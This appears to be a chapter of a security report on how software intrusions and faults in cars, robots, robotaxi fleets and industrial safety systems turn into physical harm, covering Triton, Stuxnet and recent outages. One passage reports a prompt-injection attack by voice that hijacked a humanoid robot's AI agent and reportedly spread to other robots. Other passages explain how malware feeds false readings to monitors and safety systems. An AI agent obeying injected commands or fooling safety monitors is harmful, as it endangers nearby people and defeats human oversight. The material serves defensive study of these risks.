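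A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react is too late in both cases. By then, the gentler command has put the side of the car 14 centimetres over the line, and the stronger one has moved the car 3.1 metres, entirely into the next lane. That reaction time is also optimistic. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) derives it from a Californian handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to recognise a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act. The 2.5 seconds starts when the driver sees the hazard, but after half a second the gentler command has moved the car less than 4 centimetres, so there is little to see at first. The handbook figure also describes braking by someone who is driving. *Dirty Road Can Attack* applies it to steering, arguing that drivers whose cars steer themselves are as passive about steering as other drivers are about braking. It also cites a finding that 40% of drivers failed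 to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working.

An alert can give the driver time to prevent a hazard. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) found that OpenPilot's first alert preceded the hazard by 2.7 to 6.1 seconds on average, compared with a reaction time of about 1.8 seconds to a visual warning. The faults in that study were injected without any attempt to conceal them. When Zhou and colleagues kept their false commands within the software's limits, there were hardly any alerts. False acceleration then took 5.0 seconds on average to cause a hazard, twice the driver's reaction time, yet the simulated driver prevented only one hazard in the whole set, since the extra time does not help a driver who has not noticed a problem.

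A robot arm leaves far less time to react than the car does. Suppose a hand is 20 centimetres from an arm that starts from rest and accelerates at 10 m/s² (an illustrative figure). The arm reaches the hand in 0.2 seconds, travelling at 2 metres per second. If it can brake at the same rate, it has to start braking within 0.14 seconds to stop short of the hand. No operator can react that quickly, and few monitors can recognise a false movement and start the brakes in that time. Protection such as a speed limit, a fence or unpowered motors therefore has to be in place before the movement starts.

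At the other extreme, a chemical reactor that has lost its cooling might warm by 2 °C a minute with a 30 °C margin, which leaves 15 minutes at a steady rate. Many reactions speed up as they warm, and if the heating rate doubles with every 10 °C, the time falls to about 6 minutes. Either way, an operator can read the screen, think and telephone a colleague before the plant's separate shutdown system has to act. The operator only has those minutes if the displayed temperature is correct, so the display is a more useful target for an attacker in a reactor than in a car.

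### From a wrong position to a collision

Every later step of the loop uses the state estimate, so an error in it spreads. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo et al., 2023) describes what happens when an attacker sends a driverless car false satellite signals. An intruder who altered the position estimate in the car's software would cause the same effects in the later steps.

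Suppose the car is in the middle of its lane and its position estimate slowly drifts until the estimate is 0.8 metres too far left. The planner still correctly sets the path along the centre of the lane, but the controller steers right to correct the apparent error. In systems of this kind, it makes such corrections up to 100 times a second, so the recorded error never becomes large, and if the estimate drifts slowly enough, the movement is as gentle as ordinary lane keeping. The car ends up with its right-hand wheels on the line while its estimated position is still in the centre. A further drift of half a metre puts it well into the path of a van coming up in the next lane.

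A planner normally checks the next lane before changing lanes, but here it has planned no lane change, so nothing triggers the check. Sensors that directly measure the distance to the van may still prevent a collision, because a false position on the map does not change that distance. These sensors do not help with hazards that the car can identify only from its map, such as an unfenced drop beside the road.

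*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and vehicles that use AI, gives a general reason why such errors grow. Perception, planning and control modules rarely pass on how uncertain their results are. The planner receives a position with no sign that it is doubtful, and the machine continues at full speed when it should slow down and look again. Each module also behaves correctly given its input, so testing them separately would not reveal the fault.

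Self-driving cars usually combine satellite positioning with laser scanning and motion sensors, so the other sensors should correct a single false source. Shen (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found that they do not reliably do so. On six recordings of real sensor data, false satellite signals alone produced position errors large enough to take a car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and onto the wrong side of the road in at least 91.3%. The attacker had to wait for moments when the other sensors were weak, but an intruder who can write directly to the combined position estimate would not.

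Recordings can show how far an estimate goes astray, but not whether the vehicle would crash. Shen and colleagues also drove a car-sized test chassis under its own control. Without their defence, it left its lane, and the researchers had to stop it by hand to prevent a collision. Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* that studies of sensor attacks measure the immediate deception carefully but seldom establish whether the vehicle then does anything dangerous. One exception they cite involved an actual intrusion, in which altered firmware changed sensor data inside Baidu's Apollo driving software, causing collisions and emergency braking.

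### When the stop is the hazard

Emergency braking appears in that list as a harm, although it is also the standard remedy. Feng and colleagues describe a laser pulse that creates a phantom obstacle in a car's perception, so that the car brakes hard unnecessarily. An intruder can similarly misuse a safety function without disabling it, by feeding it false input that triggers it or, as on the Vision 60 robot, by sending the stop command.

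The danger of a sudden stop depends on what is behind the car. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second with the usual two-second gap, 60 metres. If both brake equally hard, at 8 m/s², the following car needs a gap equal to the distance it covers before its driver reacts. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 45 metres and stops in time. One who takes 2.5 seconds needs 75 metres and hits the stationary car at about 15 metres per second (56 km/h). In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, false braking within the software's limits led to a hazard in 231 of 240 runs but never to an accident. The scenarios they describe have a car in front of the test vehicle and none mentioned behind it, so the lack of accidents is weak evidence about busy roads.

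Braking can also interfere with other remedies. Chen and colleagues simulated a driver who responds to a collision warning by braking hard without changing the steering angle. That is the right response to a car ahead, but it does not correct a false steering command. Their simulation gave automatic emergency braking priority over everything else, and they conclude that designers still have to resolve such conflicts between safety features.

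The choice is harder when a car has no driver to take over. Shen and colleagues have the car stop in its own lane as soon as it detects a false position, because the less time it keeps moving, the less the false estimate can push it sideways. Pulling over to the hard shoulder would leave the traffic lane clear, but the car would have to cross lanes using position information it has just found to be unreliable. On a city street at low speed, stopping in lane seems clearly better. On a motorway, stopping in lane risks a rear-end collision to avoid a sideways one, and the better option depends on how much of its surroundings the car can still detect.

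Control software can cause serious harm by choosing the wrong safety response, even without an intruder. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. The safe state was to stay still, but the software chose to pull over, which is normally safer. Cruise recalled its cars and ceased operation (Curran et al.).

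Stopping a robot or cutting its power can also be dangerous. If an arm locks its brakes while pressing someone's hand against a table, the hand stays trapped. A gripper that holds its load by suction drops it when the power goes. A walking robot such as the Unitree G1 needs its motors to stay upright, so if its power is cut, it can fall on someone nearby. A drone has to land to stop safely. For these machines, a safe stop is a controlled movement that requires working software or at least a working motor drive.

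Repeated stops cause a different kind of damage. Quarta and colleagues describe how an intruder could keep changing calibration values on a moving arm whose controller supervises speed and position. The controller would detect the unexpected movement and correctly stop the arm each time, so the robot would never do any work. The abrupt starting and stopping could also wear out its motors and brakes.

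### Energy, speed and people nearby

The severity of an injury caused by compromised software depends on the machine's mass and speed as well as on the software flaw. The energy of a moving body is ½*mv*², so a 1,500-kilogram car carries 675 kilojoules at 30 metres per second and about 19 at 5 metres per second. An intruder with complete control of a car inching out of a parking space can therefore do less harm than one with partial control of a car's steering on a motorway.

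Factory robots show the same effect. Industrial arms in reduced-speed manual mode normally move no faster than 0.25 metres per second. An arm with 30 kilograms of moving mass carries about 1 joule of kinetic energy at that speed and 60 joules at 2 metres per second. Feng and colleagues cite ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, which lists limits on the force, pressure and energy that the human body can tolerate in contact. Giving the controller a false weight for the arm or its load, one of the changes in the study by Quarta and colleagues, could make a robot exceed those limits without any change to its speed setting.

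Where people stand matters as much as the robot's energy. According to Quarta and colleagues, the YuMi's software differs only in minor ways from that of the caged IRB 140. The IRB 140 is stronger, but nobody is within its reach in normal operation, whereas people are always within reach of the YuMi's light arms. The most dangerous case is probably a powerful arm with a technician inside its cage because the panel shows manual mode, even though the software flaw is the same as when the cage was empty.

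In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, whether false steering ended in an accident depended almost entirely on the car's surroundings. False steering within the software's limits ended in an accident in all 240 runs when it was to the right, but in only one of 240 when it was to the left by the same amount. The road curved left, and the car had started in a lane closer to the right-hand guardrail.

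## When one intrusion affects many machines

The cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software and depend on the same servers, so an intruder who reaches one of these shared parts can affect the whole fleet at once.

| Shared part | What the vehicles get from it | What an intruder who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Update server | Control software, including its built-in checks | Install altered software in every vehicle |
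| Remote-operation centre | Advice, routes, orders to park | Stop the fleet, or leave stuck cars without help |
| Maps | Lane positions, speed limits, closed roads | Send every car down the same wrong road |
| Credentials | Proof that a command is genuine | Use one machine's key to command the others |
| Model parameters | Learned perception and driving behaviour | Give every car the same blind spot |

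An intruder can alter the model parameters without touching a vehicle or an update. Eslami and Yu point out that poisoned training data can weaken perception across the whole fleet. Ordinary defects spread the same way. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued the recall after several of its cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites.

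If vehicles failed independently, mass stoppages would almost never happen. Suppose each of 1,000 cars is broken down for a minute and a half a day, about a thousandth of the time. On average one car is out of action, and the chance of finding ten or more at any given moment is about one in ten million. That calculation doesn't hold if all 1,000 cars depend on one server, because they can then fail together. The same is true of redundant parts in a single machine that share a weakness.

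### A model of a city full of stopped cars

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, modelled what happens if an intruder disables many connected cars at once. They simulated ordinary traffic on a three-lane road, stopped randomly chosen cars in place, and let the others drive around them. Traffic came to a complete halt in about 85% of the runs. This figure does not estimate the chance that a real attack would block a road, because the runs covered every case up to the one in which all the cars were disabled.

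Stopped cars block a road when those in neighbouring lanes are too close together for other vehicles to pass between them. Vivek and colleagues set the threshold at 14 metres from centre to centre, twice the length of road that a car takes up in dense traffic. The chance that a road is blocked is then *P* = 1 − (1 − *b*)ᴺ, where *N* is the number of ways to pick one stopped car from each lane and *b* is the chance that any one such set blocks the road.

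On a two-lane road one kilometre long with six stopped cars in each lane, there are 36 pairs of cars that could block the road (*N*). Each pair does so with a probability of about 0.028 (*b*), so the probability that the road is blocked is 64%. Six cars per lane is less than 5% of the number in bumper-to-bumper traffic. Adding a third lane with six more stopped cars lowers the probability to about 15%, because three cars now have to line up to block the road.

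When the formula is applied to every street in Manhattan, the street network breaks into separate pieces at about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane. This is about 10% of the cars the streets can hold, or 30% of the cars on the road in medium traffic. Nearly every hospital and fire station remains within reach up to about 10 stopped cars per kilometre, but access falls sharply once the network breaks up. Each of the four largest carmakers accounts for around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. By the model's estimate, stopping every car made by one of them at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up the network, and stopping every car made by two of them would have a more than 95% chance.

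Vivek and colleagues had no real event to compare with these predictions. New York's accident records show at most about 30 accidents at once, far below the threshold. The model also places the stopped cars at random, leaves them in place, and leaves out junctions. The researchers estimated that omitting junctions would affect about one junction in the city, but that assumes cars are no more likely to stop at junctions than anywhere else.

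### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

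Such a backlog can grow quickly even when demand is only slightly above capacity. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach a person. An intruder could therefore cause a similar stoppage by making many cars ask for help at once, without controlling their brakes or steering.

In a filing to the Californian regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of the stops had causes unrelated to the traffic lights, and more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Requests began to overwhelm the staff at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably a count of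 stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. It also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

According to SFCTA, at least three of these Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers struggled to get the cars moved because Waymo's hotline was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

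Suspending the service did not clear the streets. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine, and he kept sending her locations for three hours (*Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, Mass Transit, 2026). Reports of stuck cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

The cars also stopped in clusters, rather than at random places as the Manhattan model assumes. Six of them blocked one junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven closed a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine *Fast Company*. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a certain order. He suspects that remote assistance cannot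 easily do this if it treats each car separately. Because of clustering, a few hundred stopped cars can cut off a street or a fire station long before a city reaches the 13 per kilometre at which it breaks up in the model.

### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads and elevated highways in Wuhan, though no traffic lights had failed. The first reports reached the police at about 8:57 p.m. (Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). At least 100 of the more than 1,000 cars in the local fleet stopped. A traffic officer said that passengers could open the doors but that some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours (The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system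 failure', police say*).

The police found no injuries and gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary written a hundred days later, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud, which triggered the cars' minimal risk strategy of stopping where they were. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. Baidu had still not published a cause in September, when 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had partly resumed in Wuhan's outer districts.

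If the commentary is right, each car did what its designers intended. Stopping is a cautious response when a single car loses its connection. When a hundred cars stop on the same ring roads, they become a hazard to the traffic behind them, and testing one car at a time will not reveal this fault.

Stopped cars also become harder to move over time. On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in the crowds after San Francisco's fireworks, and some ran out of battery (SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026)). Tow trucks had to remove some of them.

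None of these events was a known attack. In San Francisco, Waymo could still tell its cars to pull over and park. An intruder in control of the remote centre could prevent this and choose when to act.

### Robots that take over other robots

An attack can also spread from machine to machine without a central server. At the GEEKCon hacking competition in Shanghai in late 2025, Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai of the security firm Darknavy took over a Unitree humanoid by spoken prompt injection. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that they then used it to infect other robots, as does OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*. Both are secondary accounts, so how many robots were involved and how the attack passed between them remain uncertain. It is also unclear whether Unitree has fixed the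 flaw in the voice agent.

The evidence for the takeover itself is better. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes how Qu took control of a Unitree humanoid in front of a reporter. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Qu's colleague Xiao Xuangan said that the intruder first gains remote control, then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly.

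An attack through the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots could also spread. Makris and Finisterre described the flaw to IEEE Spectrum as "wormable", meaning that an infected robot can scan for others in range and compromise them without human help. Their published demonstration did not show an attack spreading between robots.

Infection that passes from robot to robot over Bluetooth spreads more slowly than a false update, but it is harder to stop because disconnecting the robots from the internet does not help. If each infected robot needed ten minutes to infect one neighbour (an invented figure), all 60 robots in a warehouse would be infected in about an hour. Robots in another building would be out of Bluetooth range until somebody brought an infected one there.

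### Limiting the damage, and what it costs

In a staged release, the operator sends an update to a small part of the fleet first and continues only if those vehicles behave normally. This works well against faults that appear quickly, such as software that makes cars stop, but does little against rare ones. If 40 cars out of 4,000 get the update and each drives 300 kilometres a day, together they cover 12,000 kilometres a day. At that rate, a defect that causes one crash per million kilometres will take nearly three months on average to cause its first crash. Altered software that stays inactive until a set date, like the software the researchers planted through a workshop tool in the car experiments, would pass the trial unnoticed.

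Staging also delays repairs, so the last cars to be updated keep a known flaw for longest. The vehicles themselves have to enforce the waiting period, because an intruder inside the release system could skip the stages and would probably also be able to sign the update as genuine. Some data cannot be released in stages. After the blackout, Waymo built a system for marking a region without power, so that its cars ask for fewer confirmations there. Because such a marking is useful only if it reaches every car within minutes, the system is another shared part that an intruder could misuse.

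If each vehicle has its own key, a stolen key does not work on the rest of the fleet. The maker has to install and record a different key for every machine and replace it whenever a workshop changes the computer that holds it. The keys also need protection on the server that stores them. As the Unitree and Shark cases showed, individual keys give little protection if the cloud service does not check who is asking for a key or limit what each key allows.

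Vivek and colleagues propose dividing the communications as well. If 20 separate networks each served 5% of a city's connected vehicles, an intrusion into one of them would have a less than 10% chance of breaking the city into disconnected parts. This would require paying for 20 sets of servers and staff. The estimate assumes that an intruder has to break into each network separately, but if all 20 run the same software, one flaw may give access to all of them.

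An operator can also limit what its remote centre may command. Waymo's remote assistants, about 70 people in the United States and the Philippines according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), make suggestions but do not drive the cars. This prevents the centre from sending a false steering command, but an assistant can still give bad advice. According to the same report, which cites the US transport safety board, one assistant told a car to pass a school bus that had its warning lights flashing. The limit also means that when a car is stuck and no suggestion helps, somebody has to travel to it. Smith raises the possibility that the cars in San Francisco rejected everything the assistants could recommend.

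Regulators are meanwhile asking for more central control of fleets. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let local emergency officials order robotaxis out of an area. The company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*). The rule would have helped the fire engines in San Francisco, but it also requires every operator to maintain a channel that can move many cars at once. Two minutes leave little time to check whether an order is genuine.

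The last safeguard is a car that can reject a remote command and operate safely without one. A draft Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires an automated car to cope using its on-board systems when communications are unstable or remote help fails, 凤凰网科技 reports. Smith wants a similar minimum requirement in the definition of a minimal risk condition, so that a car no longer qualifies by simply pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not.

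A car that relies less on confirmation will make more decisions alone, including some wrong ones at dark junctions. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests out of caution and is now reducing them. A car that can refuse orders may also refuse a genuine one, so emergency crews need a way to move it by hand. California's rules require access to a manual override and a voice link that the company answers within 30 seconds (California DMV). The override works even when the company's servers have failed or an intruder controls them, but anyone who can defeat its lock can also move the car.

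## Rule-based safety systems in industrial plant

A car can reject a false remote order only if part of it works independently of the network that carried the order. Industrial plants have long had such an independent part, a separate machine called a safety instrumented system, which shuts down a process when a pressure, temperature or level passes a fixed limit. Refineries, chemical works and power stations use these systems, and ships have equivalents for their engines. In 2017 intruders took control of a safety instrumented system at a Saudi refinery.

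### From the sensor to the valve

Suppose a steel vessel normally holds gas at 10 bar, and the pressure must never go far above 14 bar. Three pressure sensors, each with its own connection to the vessel, send readings to a safety controller. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) describes safety controllers as specialised industrial computers, often with several main processors, that check themselves for faults and fail in a predictable way.

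In every cycle, the controller compares each of the three readings with the 14-bar limit. If at least two are too high, it cuts the current to a shutdown valve on the feed pipe. The current holds the valve open against a spring, so the valve closes when the controller cuts the current, the power fails or a wire breaks. It then stays shut until a person resets it.

Two-out-of-three voting tolerates one faulty sensor, whether it reads too high or too low. If the true pressure is 15 bar and the sensors read 15, 15 and 3, the two correct sensors are enough to shut the process down. If the true pressure is 10 bar and one sensor is stuck at 20, the process keeps running and the controller flags that sensor for repair.

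Some failures show no sign until the system has to act. For example, a valve that has stood open for a year may have rusted in place. Engineers therefore run proof tests, simulating a high reading at each sensor and checking that the controller responds and the valve closes.

### The chance of failure on demand

A shutdown system may go years without being needed, so engineers measure it by the chance that it fails when an upset occurs. For example, a single channel (one sensor and the logic behind it) might develop dangerous faults undetected by its self-checks at a rate *λ* of one per million hours, or about one every 114 years. If a yearly proof test (*T* = 8,760 hours) finds every fault, the chance that the channel is broken rises from zero just after a test to *λT* = 0.88% just before the next, with an average of *λT*/2, or 0.44%.

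With two-out-of-three voting, the system fails only if at least two channels are broken. If the channels fail independently, the chance of this averages about (*λT*)² over the year, or 0.008%. Voting does not help against common-cause faults, such as a wrongly set limit or sludge that blocks every sensor's connection. If a share *β* = 5% of all faults are common-cause, they add *βλT*/2, or 0.022%. The total is 0.03%, and about three-quarters of it comes from common-cause faults.

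Voting also reduces false shutdowns, which cost money and create risks when a plant restarts. The table assumes that each channel falsely signals a shutdown once in 20 years, that staff repair it within a day, and that the channels again share 5% of faults.

| Arrangement | Chance of failure on demand | One false shutdown every |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.44% | 20 years |
| Two channels, either can shut down | 0.02% | 10 years |
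| Two channels, both must agree | 0.9% | 400 years |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 0.03% | 400 years |

These figures leave out the valve. If a single valve has the same fault rate as a channel, it adds another 0.44%, which cancels most of the benefit of three sensors. Plants with serious hazards therefore often fit two shutdown valves in series, so closing either one stops the flow.

This arithmetic assumes that only 5% of faults are shared between channels. If an intruder loads the same false program into all three channels, they will all give the same wrong answer, and the intruder controls the chance of failure. Even a small chance of such tampering outweighs every other cause. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the false program was in place when an upset came would raise the total from 0.03% to 0.13%, and an engineer could not use test records to check whether one in a thousand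 was the right guess. A yearly proof test might not reveal the program either, because the program could respond correctly to the test and ignore the limit only when the intruder chose.

### Layers of protection

The shutdown system is one of several layers of protection. Ordinary process control holds the vessel's pressure near 10 bar. If it fails, an alarm at 12 bar alerts an operator, who can close the feed by hand. The shutdown system acts at 14 bar. At 16 bar, the gas pressure opens a spring-loaded relief valve, which contains no software.

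Engineers estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each layer fails. Suppose the process control lets the pressure run away once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the shutdown system and relief valve each fail once in every hundred times they are needed. The expected accident rate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or one accident in a million years. The 0.01 for the shutdown system is a cautious figure, since even a system with three channels and a single valve fails only about 0.5% of the time.

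An intruder who controls the process can start the upset at will, and can also send the operator a normal reading.

| | Random faults | Intruder controls the process and display | Intruder also controls the shutdown system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upset starts | 0.1 a year | Certain | Certain |
| Operator fails to act | 0.1 | Certain | Certain |
| Shutdown system fails | 0.01 | 0.01 | Certain |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
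| Accident | 1 in a million per year | 1 in 10,000 per attack | 1 in 100 per attack |

In the last column, only the relief valve protects the vessel. The one-in-a-hundred figure may be too optimistic, because designers size a relief valve for particular upsets. An intruder who opened every feed at once or set off a runaway reaction might produce gas faster than the valve could release it. A relief valve also can't stop a turbine from spinning too fast or toxic gas from escaping through an open drain.

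The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of falsified readings in a plant. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, and E&E News, an energy news service, attributes it to the United States. While the worm changed how the centrifuges ran, it sent the monitoring system recordings of normal operation. The control-system analyst Ralph Langner found that one version also fed recordings to the plant's protection system. The protective program kept running and its rules were correct, but it did not act because the recorded inputs showed that no limit had been passed.

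### Triton, 2017

Triton, also known as Trisis and HatMan, is malware that targets safety controllers. Intruders installed it in 2017 at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The plant's safety system used Schneider Electric's Triconex Tricon controllers.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs the intrusion from public reports. By May 2017 the intruders had got past a poorly configured firewall into the company's office network. They then moved to the plant's network, and by 29 May they had reached the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* (2018), Schneider Electric's cybersecurity director, Andrew Kling, criticised the refinery for having any path between these networks.

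On 2 June, within minutes of receiving an early version of the malware, a safety controller detected a fault and shut the refinery down. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and then in their laboratory, and found nothing very unusual. They attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure, and after a week the refinery restarted with the intruders still in its network.

The second shutdown came at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August. Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant, E&E News reports. This time they looked further and noticed strange traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. Investigators from Saudi Aramco, which part-owned the refinery, then found the malware.

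Accounts differ on how many controllers acted in the second shutdown. Idaho National Laboratory counts six, while Schneider Electric said two (Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*). E&E News also reports that two shutdown systems acted but adds that the intruders had compromised at least six controllers, so six is probably the number infected.

#### Why the plant tripped

According to Idaho National Laboratory, the controllers started the shutdown because a check that compares the program across their redundant processors had failed. No pressure or temperature had passed a limit. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware.

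The check exists to catch random faults, such as a damaged memory chip in one processor, and it responds to any mismatch by making the plant safe. It caught deliberate tampering here only because the intruders had made a mistake. If they had altered all the processors identically, the check would have found no mismatch. CISA tested a version of the malware with the known bugs fixed and confirmed that it could run any code an intruder chose on the controller. Kling thought the malware would probably have gone unnoticed if the plant had not tripped.

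#### What the intruders achieved

The FBI says the intruders gained complete remote control of the safety system. They could have stopped it from responding to an upset, or made it shut the plant down at any time. They caused no known injury or physical damage. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the refinery was out of operation for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue.

The intruders' control of the safety system could have led to an explosion only if something also pushed the process past its limits. CISA thought the intruders had very likely developed a second tool to do this, but nobody had found one when it published its analysis. It concluded that people could be harmed if the process and the safety system failed together and no other safety mechanism worked. Julian Gutmanis, who led Aramco's investigation according to E&E News's sources, said the worst case was an explosion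 or a release of hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas.

The intruders seem to have meant to stay hidden, since the shutdowns led to their discovery. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announces the indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. The indictment alleges that he and others designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal, and that they later tried and failed to break into a US company with similar refineries. No court has tested these allegations.

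#### The key switch

Each Tricon controller has a physical key switch on its front panel. In the "run" position the controller should reject a new program, and in the "program" position it accepts one. Engineers are supposed to turn the key to "program" for a planned change, then turn it back and remove it. At Petro Rabigh somebody had left the switch in "program" on several controllers, and E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only those.

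Turning the key would therefore have blocked this attack at no cost, but only before the malware was installed. CISA found that once the malware was in place, the controller accepted the intruders' commands in any key position, including "run". Correcting the key position a day later would not have stopped them, although a full reset of the controller would have cleared the malware from its memory.

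Alarms on the refinery operators' screens also warned that controllers were in program mode, but procedures required operators only to acknowledge the alarms once a day, so the operators dismissed them (Idaho National Laboratory). Both the FBI and CISA's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* recommend such an alarm. Petro Rabigh's experience suggests that the alarm is of little use unless someone has to explain why the key is in program mode.

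#### Repairs

Schneider Electric first said that the malware had not used any flaw in its products. Within weeks, the company confirmed that the malware had exploited a previously unknown flaw in the controller's firmware, as Dark Reading reports. The flaw affected versions 10.0 to 10.4 and was fixed in version 11.3, released in June 2018, but in March 2022 the FBI warned that older, vulnerable controllers were still in use. Safety controllers often run for decades, and replacing their software means stopping the plant and retesting every shutdown function.

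Newer Triconex controllers also require a digital signature on a new program. CISA regards this as a temporary fix at best, because the signing certificate is stored on the same workstation that the intruders had taken over.

### Poland, December 2025

In a more recent attack, at about 7 a.m. on 29 December 2025, a steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down at a combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people in Poland. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the plant's managers assumed that one of them had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska (2026), a national incident response team, suspected an attack because it knew of others on the same day, and spent more than three months confirming that it was one.

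According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the intruder first broke into a wind farm. The farm and the heating plant shared a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with its sites, and any device on the network could contact any other. The heating plant's device on this network still had its factory password. The intruder explored the plant's own network for a week, then stopped the controllers that ran the turbine and water treatment and set passwords that locked the staff out.

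The staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, which kept the outage short. No customer lost heat or electricity. The reset also erased the controllers' records, and the intruder was still in the network when the repairs began. CERT Polska recommends that operators block direct communication between devices on such networks and change default passwords. It found that the same weakness was common in Poland when it investigated.

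Stopping a turbine puts it in its safe state, which protects the machinery and staff, so the immediate danger at the plant was small. However, the attack came during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures, and a longer stoppage could have harmed customers who depended on the plant for heat.

On the same day, an intruder damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms. The farms lost contact with their grid operators but continued to generate electricity (CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*). Many of their controllers accepted corrupted firmware. Some had a signature check that could have rejected it, but nobody had switched it on. Even with the check on, intruders could have bypassed it through CVE-2024-2617, a flaw that the manufacturer, Hitachi Energy, fixed in version 13.7.7.

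In two cases the intruder also disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate the affected equipment. Relays serve a similar purpose to a refinery's shutdown system. Disabling a relay does not affect the electricity supply until a fault occurs, and then the damage may spread before another device cuts the power.

At Petro Rabigh and at the Polish heating plant, the confirmed physical effect was a stoppage, which staff first mistook for an ordinary failure. At Petro Rabigh in 2017, that mistake gave the intruders two more months. The Polish plant avoided a similar delay because staff reported the stoppage even though they thought they knew its cause.

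### Where the strength lies and where it fails

A rule-based safety system is strong because it is small. A program that shuts down a process according to ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible combinations of inputs, which engineers can test in 17 minutes at one a second. With 30 conditions there are about a billion combinations, which would take 34 years to test at that rate, and timers or memory in the program add to the number. Shutdown functions can stay small because the hazard can be defined by a few measurable limits and the plant has an obvious safe state, neither of which is true of a car.

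The program in a rule-based safety system may also go unchanged for years, so any difference from the approved copy is suspicious, whereas a learned controller's parameters change with each retraining. Engineers can only detect a difference if they check the right place. Triton altered the copy of the firmware running in the controller's memory, so an engineer who checked the approved program on the workstation would have found nothing wrong. A compromised controller may also return a false copy when an engineer requests the program it is running.

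Testing every combination of inputs shows that the program was correct when tested, but not that the same program will be running when the pressure rises. Triton was designed to alter the program after testing.

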